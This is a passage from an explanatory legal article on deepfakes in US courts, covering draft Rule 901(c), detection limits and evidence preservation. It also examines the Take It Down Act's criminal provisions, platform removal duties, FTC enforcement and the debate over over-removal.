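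The same panel included forensic researchers Farid, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University, and James Horan of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory. It also included an expert witness in digital forensics and someone who works on litigation support for the federal defenders. Brinsa notes that coverage focused on the industry's warnings and gave the researchers' side much less attention.

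Their other public statements are not optimistic. In June, PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reported that Farid had come to doubt his ability to spot fakes. *Deepfakes in Court*, which Subrahmanian co-wrote, says there is "no foolproof way today" to classify media as authentic or AI-generated. But methods that aren't foolproof can still be useful, as DNA testing and fingerprinting are. Farid is also still working on exposing fakes, according to Bassett's profile *Dartmouth's Hany Farid Confronts the Rise of AI-Generated Fakes* (2026), which appeared six days after the panel.

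Even if Anderson's prediction about software that sorts any image from the internet is correct, examiners could still solve many individual cases. An examiner in a lawsuit may have the original file, the suspect's phone and an hour of genuine footage from the same room, whereas software that scans uploads has only the uploaded file.

### Ordinary proof

The best evidence often comes from outside the file. Daniel Capra, a law professor who is the committee's reporter, has proposed a list of facts that could support a claim of fabrication, including missing metadata, gaps in the record of who held the file, the absence of the original, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the list's eight entries describe something a person could see or hear in the recording.

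An alibi is the simplest example. If a video seems to show a man shouting at a customer in Denver on 3 May, and his passport stamps, hotel bill and two colleagues put him in Lisbon that day, he has little need for a detector. Such records can be much stronger evidence than a detector's result. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 clips are fake. If half the people in the fakes can produce records like his, and such records also exist through mistake or fraud for 1% of the genuine clips, then 25 fakes and about 10 genuine clips have an alibi. Around 70% of the clips with an alibi are therefore fake, compared with 32% of those the detector flagged. If the detector also flags a clip with an alibi, and errors in the records are unrelated to the detector's errors, the chance that the clip is fake rises to about 96%.

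An alibi only works if the recording can be tied to a particular place and time, which is often not possible with a fake voicemail or a nude image against a plain background. For a fake image, the source photograph may be more useful. Nudification tools and face swaps usually start from an existing picture, and the output may keep the same tilt of the head, expression and strands of hair. If a student can put her yearbook portrait beside the fake and the faces line up exactly, a juror can see what happened without an expert's help. The fake body may also lack a scar or birthmark that she has, but proving this means discussing her body in front of strangers, which few people would want to do.

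Records of how a recording was made can prove that it is synthetic. An AI company may hold the account name, the uploaded photograph, the prompt and the time, and a plaintiff can ask the court for a subpoena to get them. If the software ran on the maker's own computer, the evidence may be on the hard drive, which the police can search with a warrant. These records also show who made the recording, which a detector can't do. Companies don't keep them forever, so a victim's lawyer should write early to ask the company to preserve them.

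Messages and admissions can also show that an image or recording is synthetic. In the Pennsylvania school case, if the two boys pleaded guilty, as the families allege, nobody needs to run a detector on the images.

### What an examination costs, and who pays

According to NAPCO, a digital forensic expert costs from a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting to several thousand dollars for a project, and much more in high-profile cases. Court testimony usually adds to the bill, as does having to answer a report from the other side's expert.

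In an American civil case, each side normally pays its own expert, even if it wins, unless a statute provides otherwise. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert and divide the fee between the parties, but judges seldom do. In a criminal case, the state pays for the prosecution's examiner, and a court can fund one for a defendant who can't afford one. A victim who reports a crime may therefore get a free examination if the police take up the case.

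Under a draft federal rule, a party who calls an item a deepfake would have to produce evidence of this first, and so bear the initial expense, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Delfino (2025), in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*, warns that such disputes may widen the gap between rich and poor litigants. A company facing a fake recording of its chief executive can easily spend several thousand dollars on an expert, but a tenant whose landlord produces a fake recording of her making threats probably can't.

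Free help is scarce. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfake Rapid Response Force that checks disputed media, but it serves journalists and human rights defenders, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025). Grossman's tool would be free if it worked. For most private people, the cheapest evidence is what they can gather themselves, such as the source photograph, travel records and saved messages. Paying an expert makes sense mainly when a lot of money or someone's liberty is at stake. An expert could easily cost more than the $750 award under California's publicity statute.

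## Deepfakes as court evidence: Mendones and the draft Rule 901(c)

Deepfakes can put a victim in three positions in court. She may offer a fake of herself as proof of what someone did to her. She may face a fake that the other side offers as genuine. Or she may offer a genuine recording, such as a threatening voicemail, that the other side claims is a deepfake.

Before a jury sees a recording, the party offering it (the proponent) has to authenticate it by showing that it is what they say it is. The other party (the opponent) can object. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied in some form, uses the lowest of the standards described earlier. A recording can pass even if the judge doubts it, as long as a reasonable jury could find it genuine. Testimony from someone who was there is usually enough. Rule 902 requires no outside evidence of authenticity for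 some items, such as newspapers.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c), which would raise the threshold once the opponent offers some evidence that AI fabricated the item. The burdens would fall like this:

| The victim's position | What the proponent must show now | What the draft would change |
|---|---|---|
| She offers a fake as proof of a wrong | She must offer enough for a reasonable jury to find that it is the fake she describes | Nothing |
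| She faces a fake | The other side must offer enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine | If she offers evidence of fabrication, the other side must convince the judge that it is probably genuine |
| The other side calls her genuine recording fake | She must offer enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine | If the other side offers evidence of fabrication, she must convince the judge that it is probably genuine |

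### Offering a fake as a fake

Suppose a man posts a recording that uses an AI clone of his ex-wife's voice to fake a confession to theft, and she sues him for defamation. She can authenticate the recording by testifying that she saw it on his account and saved it. The jury can then hear the recording, but she still has to persuade the jurors that the confession is false and that he is responsible for the recording.

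A prosecutor has to meet a higher standard of proof. In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, links the verdict to the difficulty of proving that AI made something. But juries don't give reasons, so the jurors may have doubted another part of the case.

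Without an exception, the draft rule could lead to an absurd dispute in which the defendant agrees with the victim that AI made the recording, then argues that the judge must exclude it because nobody can show that it is authentic. Capra, the committee's reporter, addressed this in a memo of 15 September 2026. According to Brinsa, Capra's version exempts any fake that a party openly presents as a fake.

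### Facing a fake: Mendones

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in a California state court, seems to be one of the first cases in which a judge caught a deepfake that a party had offered as genuine. The plaintiffs submitted video of a supposed witness. The voice was flat and disjointed, the face was blurry, and every few seconds the figure twitched and repeated an expression. The woman depicted was a real person who also appeared in a genuine exhibit, so Judge Victoria Kolakowski could compare the two.

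The metadata of one video also conflicted with the plaintiffs' account. According to commentary that Capra collected for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but their account depended on features that only an iPhone 15 or newer has.

In September 2025 Kolakowski dismissed the whole case as a sanction. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected the use of AI but had not proved it, and she refused. A judge can sanction a defendant who submits a fake by entering judgment against him.

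The fake in *Mendones* was clumsy. Newer generators rarely make people twitch, and anyone can edit metadata. *United States v. Hernandez*, a federal case in Texas, is more worrying. A confidential informant gave prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The government later dropped the charges without explanation, and the falsehood became public only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa points out that nobody has established that AI made the material. Even if it did, draft Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, because the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, don't apply to grand juries.

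Private people may be most exposed to deepfake evidence in family court. At a panel covered by ABA Journal, a speaker named Embry imagined a husband who brings an audiotape of threats to a domestic assault case. Embry expected the judge to think that "it's probably valid". Judge Erica Yew of California has warned that forged audio could easily lead to a protective order. A judge may issue a temporary order after hearing only one side, so the person on the tape may get no chance to object until the order is in force.

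Louisiana's Act 250, passed in 2025, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that the evidence was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without disclosing that. The requirement gives lawyers a reason to ask a client for the original file. It does not cover people who represent themselves, who are common in family court.

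### The draft Rule 901(c), step by step

The draft that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included in its May 2026 report works like this:

1. A party who plans to present evidence that generative AI fabricated an item gives the other parties reasonable notice before trial. There is no fixed deadline, because people discover fakes at different times, and the judge can excuse late notice.
2. That party offers evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. The judge asks whether a reasonable person could find that AI made all or part of the item. Simply saying "that's a deepfake" is not enough.
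3. The proponent must then convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. If the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced, the jury never sees the item.
4. If the item gets in, the opponent can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

The third step is the main change. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 35% chance that a recording is genuine, but can see how a reasonable jury might believe it. Under Rule 901(a) the jury would hear it, but under the draft the judge would exclude it. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at this step, because someone who knows the speaker well can still mistake a good fake for a genuine recording.

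It is less clear what satisfies the second step. Capra's September memo proposes eight facts that could help. Four came up earlier (missing metadata, custody gaps, absent originals and contradicting evidence). The other four are inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits or compression marks, glitches in the sound or its timing, and the proponent's known use of generative AI tools.

A victim can look for most of these facts without an expert, but many genuine recordings share some of them. If a woman received a threatening video through a messaging app and later replaced her phone, she may have no original and almost no metadata. Her ex-husband could cite both gaps as signs of fabrication. A judge would have to decide whether a reasonable jury could find fabrication on that evidence alone. It probably couldn't, because such gaps are so common.

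A sworn denial is a harder case. If the supposed speaker testifies "I never said that", a jury could believe her and conclude that the recording is fake, so the second step, read literally, may require only her testimony. This would help a victim who can't afford an expert, but would equally help a man who lies about a genuine voicemail. The draft note rules out "a broad claim" of deepfake but doesn't address specific sworn denials.

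The draft also covers only generative AI. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, persuaded the committee to adopt this limit, arguing that a rule about all AI could lead to challenges to security footage merely because someone had sharpened it with AI. Capra adds that standard tools will catch other fakes more easily. But a victim often can't tell which kind of software someone used against her. The committee has asked experts whether the rule should cover all AI.

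### When the other side calls a genuine recording fake

As deepfakes become easier to make, people can more easily deny real recordings, an effect the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the plaintiff asked Tesla to confirm that a video of Elon Musk talking about Autopilot's safety was authentic. Tesla declined, arguing that Musk is famous and could be a target for deepfakes. The judge rebuked the company because every famous person could use the same excuse, according to Mitchell, a law student writing for a Berkeley law journal's blog.

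Judges have dealt with similar tactics for years. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, since nothing connected the demonstration to his own case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge overturned a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The draft note on Rule 901(c) cites both cases as evidence that existing rules can handle lawyers who argue that no recording can be trusted.

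The most useful decision for victims may be *State v. Amyda*, a sexual assault case that the Iowa Court of Appeals decided in January 2026. The victim recognised her body, clothing and room in the video. According to Hansen's *Deepfakes May Be Fiction, But They Carry Real Evidentiary Risks In Court*, the court held that her testimony was enough under Rule 901 and that the defendant's unsupported claim of a deepfake raised no genuine question. In October the Iowa Supreme Court held that merely suggesting a video could be a deepfake doesn't keep it out of evidence, according to the law blog internetcases.

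New York's highest court has been stricter with proponents. In *Matter of M.S.*, nobody could produce the original camera feed, and nobody explained a significant part of the clips' chain of custody (the record of who held them and when). The court found the foundation inadequate, reasoning that relying on matching details is risky because a fake can include real people and places. Capra reads the decision as requiring the proponent to show that a video isn't a deepfake even when the opponent has given no reason to suspect one. If other courts read it that way, a New York victim with a genuine clip but no original could have it excluded because the opponent called it fake without any support. The second step of the draft rule would prevent this in federal court.

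Canada has chosen guidance for judges over a new rule. The Canadian Judicial Council published its updated guidelines in October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). According to Lee, a defence lawyer, they are not binding and create no new law. Under the guidelines, judges should not accept a claim that evidence is synthetic just because the technology exists, or dismiss it without considering it. Ontario is going further with civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text of the rules was due in November.

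### Offering a detector's result

Suppose a woman facing a fake recording runs it through an online detector, which scores it as 94% fake. If an expert witness relies on that score, Rule 702 applies. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. If the detector does badly on new or compressed files, the testimony could fail the last two requirements.

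If she offers the printout without an expert, Rule 702 may not apply. She would still have to authenticate the result, for example with evidence that the software "produces an accurate result" under Rule 901(b)(9), but the threshold for authentication is lower than the one for expert reliability. A man offering a fake could get a "94% authentic" printout before the jury in the same way.

The committee published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 to close the gap. It would have applied the Rule 702 requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert. Some of the 70 or so commenters thought the rule unnecessary for now, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover only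 AI and to require advance notice. Under the new version, the proponent would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances strong validation studies could replace the expert.

The note to the new draft suggests asking whether anyone tested the system in conditions like those of the case, whether independent evaluators had access to it, and whether the other side knows enough about how it works. Many detector companies would find these questions hard to answer. A vendor's test on clean studio video is weak evidence of how well its detector works on a voicemail that five people have forwarded.

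The committee then put Rule 707 on hold. Even if the rule takes effect, a detector's score might still help a victim with the second step of Rule 901(c). Rule 707 concerns evidence at trial, and a judge deciding a preliminary question about admissibility is generally not bound by the rules of evidence. The judge could therefore consider a score the jury never hears about, and give it little weight if the detector's error rate is unknown.

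### Fifteen judges, and the case for waiting

Before changing the rules, the committee wanted to know how often courts encounter deepfakes. The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm, surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 had faced a challenge in which one side alleged that an image or recording was a deepfake. Two-thirds of those 15 had seen one such challenge across 2024 and 2025, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

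Of the judges who had never faced such a challenge, 82% said they would want some initial showing before looking into it. Among the judges who described the showing they would want, 42% would accept something modest, such as an affidavit, and only 3% would insist on an expert.

The survey can't count fakes that nobody questioned, and it doesn't cover state courts, which hear nearly all divorce and custody cases. A Virginia state judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images, according to Brinsa. Yew has said she knows of no repository where courts can report deepfakes. Fifteen is best read as the number of responding judges who remember an open dispute. The number who have seen a deepfake without knowing it could be much larger.

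Still, there is a reasonable case for waiting. Few reported decisions deal with deepfakes, and judges seem able to reject unsupported accusations under existing rules. A new procedure could also cause expensive pretrial disputes between experts in cases that would otherwise have none. The committee plans to keep a finished text ready and adopt it if the existing rules prove inadequate. Of the 15 judges with experience, only five wanted the rules changed, compared with 55% of the others, though 15 is too few to show much.

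Capra makes the opposing case. Rulemaking is slow, and even if the committee had approved the draft for public comment in May 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, a draft approved next spring could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. He also argues that judges, who see disputed evidence repeatedly, will be better than jurors at spotting fakes. Judges probably can't see or hear the signs of a fake any better than anyone else, but they can hold a hearing, consider the file's history at length and ask for more evidence, while jurors can only weigh what the parties show them.

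The survey answers are mostly relevant to the draft's second step, since most judges would already ask for some reason to suspect a fake. They don't show that the third step is unnecessary. Under the current rules, a judge who thinks a recording is probably fake may still have to let the jury hear it.

Delfino would give judges still more control. Under her proposal, the judge alone would decide whether a disputed recording is genuine and would tell jurors to accept that decision. Jurors would never hear lawyers argue about its authenticity, which could reduce the liar's dividend. In her submission to the committee, Delfino (2025) argued that the usual methods of authentication, such as witness testimony and metadata, may not catch AI manipulation. Capra (2024) reviewed an earlier version of her proposal, along with others, in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

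Under this plan, if a judge wrongly found that a recording of a woman was real, she would lose the chance to convince the jury that it was fake. In a criminal trial, telling jurors to accept a disputed recording against the defendant would also raise serious constitutional questions. The committee's draft avoids both problems by letting the person disputing the recording still argue to the jury that it is fake.

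In October 2026 the committee heard from its panel of experts, some of whom doubted that detection will ever be reliable. Their doubt could be a reason to adopt the draft, because it relies on a file's history as well as its content. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, partly over the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. For now, a victim in federal court can use only the existing rules.

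### Saving proof before a takedown

When a platform removes a fake, it may also remove the victim's best evidence. It is therefore worth spending a few minutes saving the material before filing a complaint, though not days if an intimate image is spreading. As noted earlier, the police should do the copying if the image shows a minor. Otherwise she needs five things:

- The exact address of the post and of the account that posted it. An app usually hides the address, but its "copy link" button gives it. Account names change, so a screenshot of the profile helps as well.
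- The date and time, with the time zone. A screen recording that starts at the profile and scrolls to the post shows how the two connect.
- The file itself, in the best quality she can download. She should keep one copy that she never opens in an editor.
- A hash of that file. Windows and macOS both include a command that computes one. If she emails it to her lawyer the same day, she can show later that nobody has changed the file since.
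- A witness who opens the link on another device and writes down what they see. In a defamation case, that person can also testify that someone other than the victim saw the fake. A friend is usually a better choice than her lawyer, because a lawyer who has to testify generally can't also argue the case at trial.

Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy matches the original data, usually by comparing hashes, so that nobody has to testify about the copying. As Hansen notes, a matching hash doesn't prove that the original shows something that really happened.

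Federal law lets the police require a platform to preserve its account records for 90 days and extend that period, while a private person can only ask. A victim can also write to the person who posted the fake and tell him to keep his files. If he expects a lawsuit and deletes them to keep them from her, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume the files would have hurt his case. The letter also warns him, so a lawyer may prefer to secure the platform's records first.

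A victim with a genuine recording should keep the original file and the phone that made it, because they are the best answer to a claim that the recording is fake. She should also not enhance it. In *State v. Puloka*, a 2024 murder trial in Washington state, the judge excluded cellphone footage that the defence had sharpened with AI software. The forensic video community did not generally accept the software's method, which fills in missing pixels by prediction.

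## Intimate images: the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act is the main federal law on sexual deepfakes. Congress passed it after high school students used nudification tools in 2023 to turn photographs of clothed classmates into nude images. One of those classmates, Elliston Berry, was 14, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025.

The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and this provision took effect immediately. It also requires platforms to remove such images on request, and gave them until 19 May 2026 to prepare. A victim can use both provisions at the same time. A platform must act on little more than a signed statement, whereas a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

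### What prosecutors must prove

Congress calls a sexual deepfake a "digital forgery". Under the text of the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a conviction for publishing one that shows an adult requires proof of all of these:

- The defendant knowingly published the image through an online service.
- The image is intimate. The Act borrows its definition from a 2022 law, which covers nudity, sexual acts and some images of sexual fluids.
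- The woman in it is identifiable by her face, her likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark.
- Someone made or altered the image by technological means, and a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".
- She did not consent to its publication. Agreeing that someone may make an image is not consent to publish it.
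- She had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The prosecutor has to show that the image is fake and that it looks real. The victim can usually prove the first by testifying that she never posed for the image. The second gets easier to prove as image generators improve, but this requirement excludes cartoons, crude cut-and-paste jobs and anything else an ordinary viewer would recognize as fake.

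The Act is harder to apply to borderline fakes. Beck reports that in the first case under the Act, described below, one victim thought the AI images looked glossy and mismatched, and that the body wasn't like hers. That probably doesn't defeat the charge, because a reasonable person wouldn't know what her body looks like. The defendant pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide.

A label raises a similar question, because a large "AI-generated" stamp across the picture might make it distinguishable from an authentic one. A caption beside the picture or the name of the website may not count, since the test concerns the image itself. In June 2026 a federal judge found probable cause to seize CFAKE.com, even though the site's name strongly suggested that the pictures were fake. But probable cause is a much lower standard than the one a jury would apply.

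Several common kinds of deepfake fall outside the crime altogether:

- Cloned voices, and fake videos with no nudity or sexual content. A picture that puts a woman in a bikini is humiliating but probably not "intimate" under the definition.
- Images that someone makes and keeps on his own phone.
- The work of the company whose software made the image, unless the company itself publishes it.

Posting a fake on a public website clearly counts as publishing it, but sending it to one friend in a private message might not, because the Act doesn't define "publish".

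The Act has a separate offence for authentic images, with the same maximum sentence. A defendant who claims that an alleged deepfake is a real photograph could therefore still face that second charge, but prosecutors would have to show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person pictured expected privacy when the photograph was taken or obtained.

For images of minors, prosecutors don't have to prove lack of consent or harm. They have to prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. A boy who shares a fake nude of a classmate "as a joke" may deny that intent, but prosecutors can often show it from the messages he sent with the image. The worst material falls under older federal laws on child sexual abuse images, which carry much longer sentences.

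Publishing a forgery carries up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and up to three if they are a minor. Threatening to publish one in order to intimidate, extort or distress someone carries up to 18 months if the person shown is an adult and 30 months if they are a minor. A judge must also order a convicted publisher to pay restitution under the same rules as for stalking, which cover losses such as therapy costs and missed income. Restitution is the only money the Act itself provides for victims, and they receive it only if the defendant is convicted and can pay.

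### What a removal request must contain

A removal request needs far less. The Act lists four items, all in writing:

1. A physical or electronic signature, from the person in the image or someone she has authorised.
2. Enough information for the platform to find the image. A direct link is best.
3. A brief statement that she believes in good faith that the publication was not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform to judge this.
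4. Contact details.

None of these is proof. She doesn't have to send identification, swear an oath, hire an expert or name the person who posted the image. She also doesn't have to say whether the picture is real or AI-made. The platform has to remove it either way, so the unreliability of detection software hardly matters here.

The removal rules may also cover fakes that the criminal law does not. They apply to any "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person published without that person's consent, and they omit the criminal law's requirement that a reasonable person would take the image for real. On that reading, an obviously fake nude qualifies for removal even though publishing it is not a federal crime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rules, says in its guide for businesses that they cover images created or altered with software or AI.

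The Act is less clear about what a platform may ask for before it removes an image. The law firm ZwillGen says that what triggers the duty to remove is perhaps the most significant question the Act leaves open. A platform could argue that it needs to check who is asking, because a request counts only if it comes from the person in the picture. The victim could answer that Congress listed four items for a request and proof of identity isn't one of them. A platform that required a passport scan from everyone would be taking a legal risk and would deter many of the people the Act is meant to help.

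### Forty-eight hours, and the copies

Once a platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. The Act doesn't extend this deadline for weekends or holidays. Within the same 48 hours, the platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies, and the victim doesn't have to report each one.

The words "known" and "identical" limit this duty considerably. If 40 accounts have reposted the same file, an exact hash will find all 40 copies with very little computation. If ten of those accounts had cropped the picture or taken a screenshot of it first, the hash would miss their copies. A platform could argue that the altered copies aren't identical, even if a victim says they look identical to anyone who sees them. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists the meaning of "reasonable efforts" among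 the Act's uncertainties.

The Act also doesn't clearly require a platform to block a removed image if someone uploads it again later. The FTC's guide only suggests this, advising businesses to consider hashing the content they remove and sharing the hashes with StopNCII or, for images of minors, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Until a court or the FTC goes further, victims will probably have to file a new request each time a copy reappears.

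### Which services must comply

A service is covered if it serves the public and either mainly hosts material from its users or publishes non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The FTC lists social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming services as examples that may qualify. Small and non-profit services are not exempt, so a volunteer-run forum has the same 48-hour deadline as Instagram. People don't need an account to file a request.

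The Act exempts email, broadband providers, and sites that mostly publish content they choose themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section. ZwillGen thinks collaboration tools and hosting services might be covered, depending on how the FTC reads the definition. The Act doesn't exempt encrypted messaging apps, but the companies that run them can act only on what a recipient reports.

The FTC's warning letters show that it regards some nudification websites as covered platforms. These sites don't look much like forums, since a user uploads a photograph and gets back a fake. The second part of the definition would fit a site that keeps fakes in a public gallery, but it fits less well if the site gives each image to a single customer and stores nothing.

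### If a platform refuses

The Act doesn't let a victim sue the platform or the person who posted the image. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill before Congress, would let her sue the poster. If a platform ignores her, she can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to act.

A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" is treated as having broken an FTC rule and faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, ignoring 1,000 could lead to penalties of up to about $53 million. A large social network could easily pay that, but a single penalty could close a volunteer-run forum. Civil penalties go to the US Treasury, not the victim.

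The Act also protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith because the facts make unlawful publication apparent, even if the publication turns out to have been lawful. A platform that removes every reported image without looking at it might fall outside this wording, because nothing was "apparent" to it, but Section 230 and its own terms of service would usually protect it. The Act gives no matching protection to a platform that reviews a request carefully, decides in good faith that it is false, and turns out to be wrong. That platform's best defence is to argue that it complied "reasonably" with the Act.

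### Enforcement since May 2026

The week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Discord, Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the agency opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, a website for complaints about platforms, according to the FTC (2026). Such letters also help the agency seek civil penalties later. It can generally collect them only from a company that knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful, and a company that has received a letter can hardly claim it didn't know.

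The FTC then sent sharper letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, noting that they appeared to give people no way to request removal (FTC, 2026). The template the FTC published, dated 20 May, asked each company to contact the agency within 48 hours with a plan to comply, and said the letter was not a formal finding that the company had broken the law. Having no request process is the easiest violation to prove, because an investigator only has to visit the site. Proving that a platform mishandled a particular request is harder, because the FTC needs the request, the time it arrived, and evidence that the image was still up 48 hours later.

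The agency doesn't appear to have sued any platform under the Act yet. In October it did sue the operator of a paid "sextortion relief" service, alleging that the business misled victims into believing it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks (FTC, 2026). That suit concerns a different kind of wrong, but it is a useful warning to anyone searching for help after finding a fake of herself. Removal requests, StopNCII and FTC complaints are free.

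The Justice Department has gone further in enforcing the Act's criminal provisions. James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Prosecutors believe he is the first person convicted under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and sent one victim's co-workers videos that appeared to show her having sex with her father.

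Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced him in September to 15 years for all the crimes together. The forgery charge carries at most two years, so most of the sentence must come from the other charges. Someone who only posts a fake of one ex-girlfriend shouldn't expect a sentence nearly that long.

Police identified Strahler quickly but had trouble stopping him. Officers in Hilliard, Ohio, questioned him two days after a woman reported the messages, and he admitted sending them. They arrested him, and he received an order not to contact her. Three months later her co-workers began receiving the images. The Act didn't exist when police first arrested him, and Cole notes that Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes. Federal agents arrested him in June 2025, after more women had come forward.

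Prosecutors in New York charged two more men in May 2026. They allege that Cornelius Shannon published at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women, and that Arturo Hernandez published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, including some who aren't public figures. Viewers had seen Shannon's albums millions of times, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Both men are presumed innocent. Beck reports that one of Hernandez's albums allegedly used graduation pictures from a high school yearbook, and that the FBI traced Shannon by comparing his profile picture with driver's licence records.

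In June the government also seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of women. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police had alerted American authorities to the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice. The seizure spared the women shown from sending a separate request for each image to a site that might well have ignored them all. But it took away only the web addresses, so anyone who has copies of the files can post them elsewhere.

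All of these cases involve many victims, many images or a man who wouldn't stop. Beck doubts that the Act will work well against more isolated abuse, such as a single fake of a colleague. Experts interviewed for Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) also warned that these prosecutions are getting harder. A victim of a single anonymous post probably has a better chance with the removal rules than with the police, though she loses nothing by trying both.

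### Do requests without proof lead to over-removal?

The harshest critics think Congress made removal too easy. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate images are a serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Cole reports that online speech advocates have also criticised the 48-hour limit because it could be misused.

The worry arises partly because the Take It Down Act lacks copyright law's protections against wrongful takedowns. Someone who files a copyright takedown notice must state under penalty of perjury that they are entitled to act for the owner, and may owe damages for a knowingly false claim. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, after which the service normally restores the material within 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. The Take It Down Act doesn't require platforms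 to tell the person who posted an image why it was removed, consider an objection or restore the image, and it sets no penalty for a false request.

Platforms also have a financial incentive to remove posts without checking the requests. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 10% chance of being truthful. If the FTC caught every wrongful refusal and won the maximum penalty, refusing would cost the platform $5,309 on average. If it caught one in 1,000, refusing would cost about $5.31. Losing one post might cost a few cents in advertising, and a five-minute review by a moderator might cost $2. Removing the post without review is therefore the cheapest choice in both cases.

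Supporters worry more about platforms leaving abusive images up. Ted Cruz, the senator who introduced the bill, said in the White House's *ICYMI* (2025) that technology companies could no longer "turn a blind eye" to such images, and gave credit to Berry and three other campaigners. There is a good practical argument for not asking victims for proof. A victim can't easily prove that she never consented, because no document records the absence of consent, and she can't reliably prove that a picture is synthetic. If the platform could leave the image up while the two sides argued, thousands of people might download it. A platform can usually restore a lawful picture that it wrongly removed for a week, but it can't reverse the exposure once a whole school has seen a fake nude.

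The censorship worry seems to me overstated for most speech, because the Act covers only nude or sexual images. A politician can't use it to remove a video of his own speech, and a moderator who looks at the video can see that in seconds. The danger is greater for adult performers and for news. Performers post sexual images lawfully, and a rival or a hostile ex-partner could pose as the person shown and have the performer's work removed. The Act's criminal provisions exclude matters of public concern, which generally get more protection under the First Amendment, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains, but the removal rules contain no such exception. If a newspaper's social media account published a nude photograph that a senator had sent to an intern, the senator could file a removal request that meets every requirement.

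So far the enforcement record gives neither side much support. The FTC's known warnings went to services that apparently had no request process, not to a platform that had rejected a doubtful claim, so there is little sign of the agency punishing careful moderation. But a dozen companies in an obviously risky business had apparently done nothing by the day after a deadline they had known about for a year. Measuring over-removal would require knowing how many requests platforms receive, how many they refuse and how many removals were mistakes. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish these figures, and people who lose a post may never learn that the Act was the reason.

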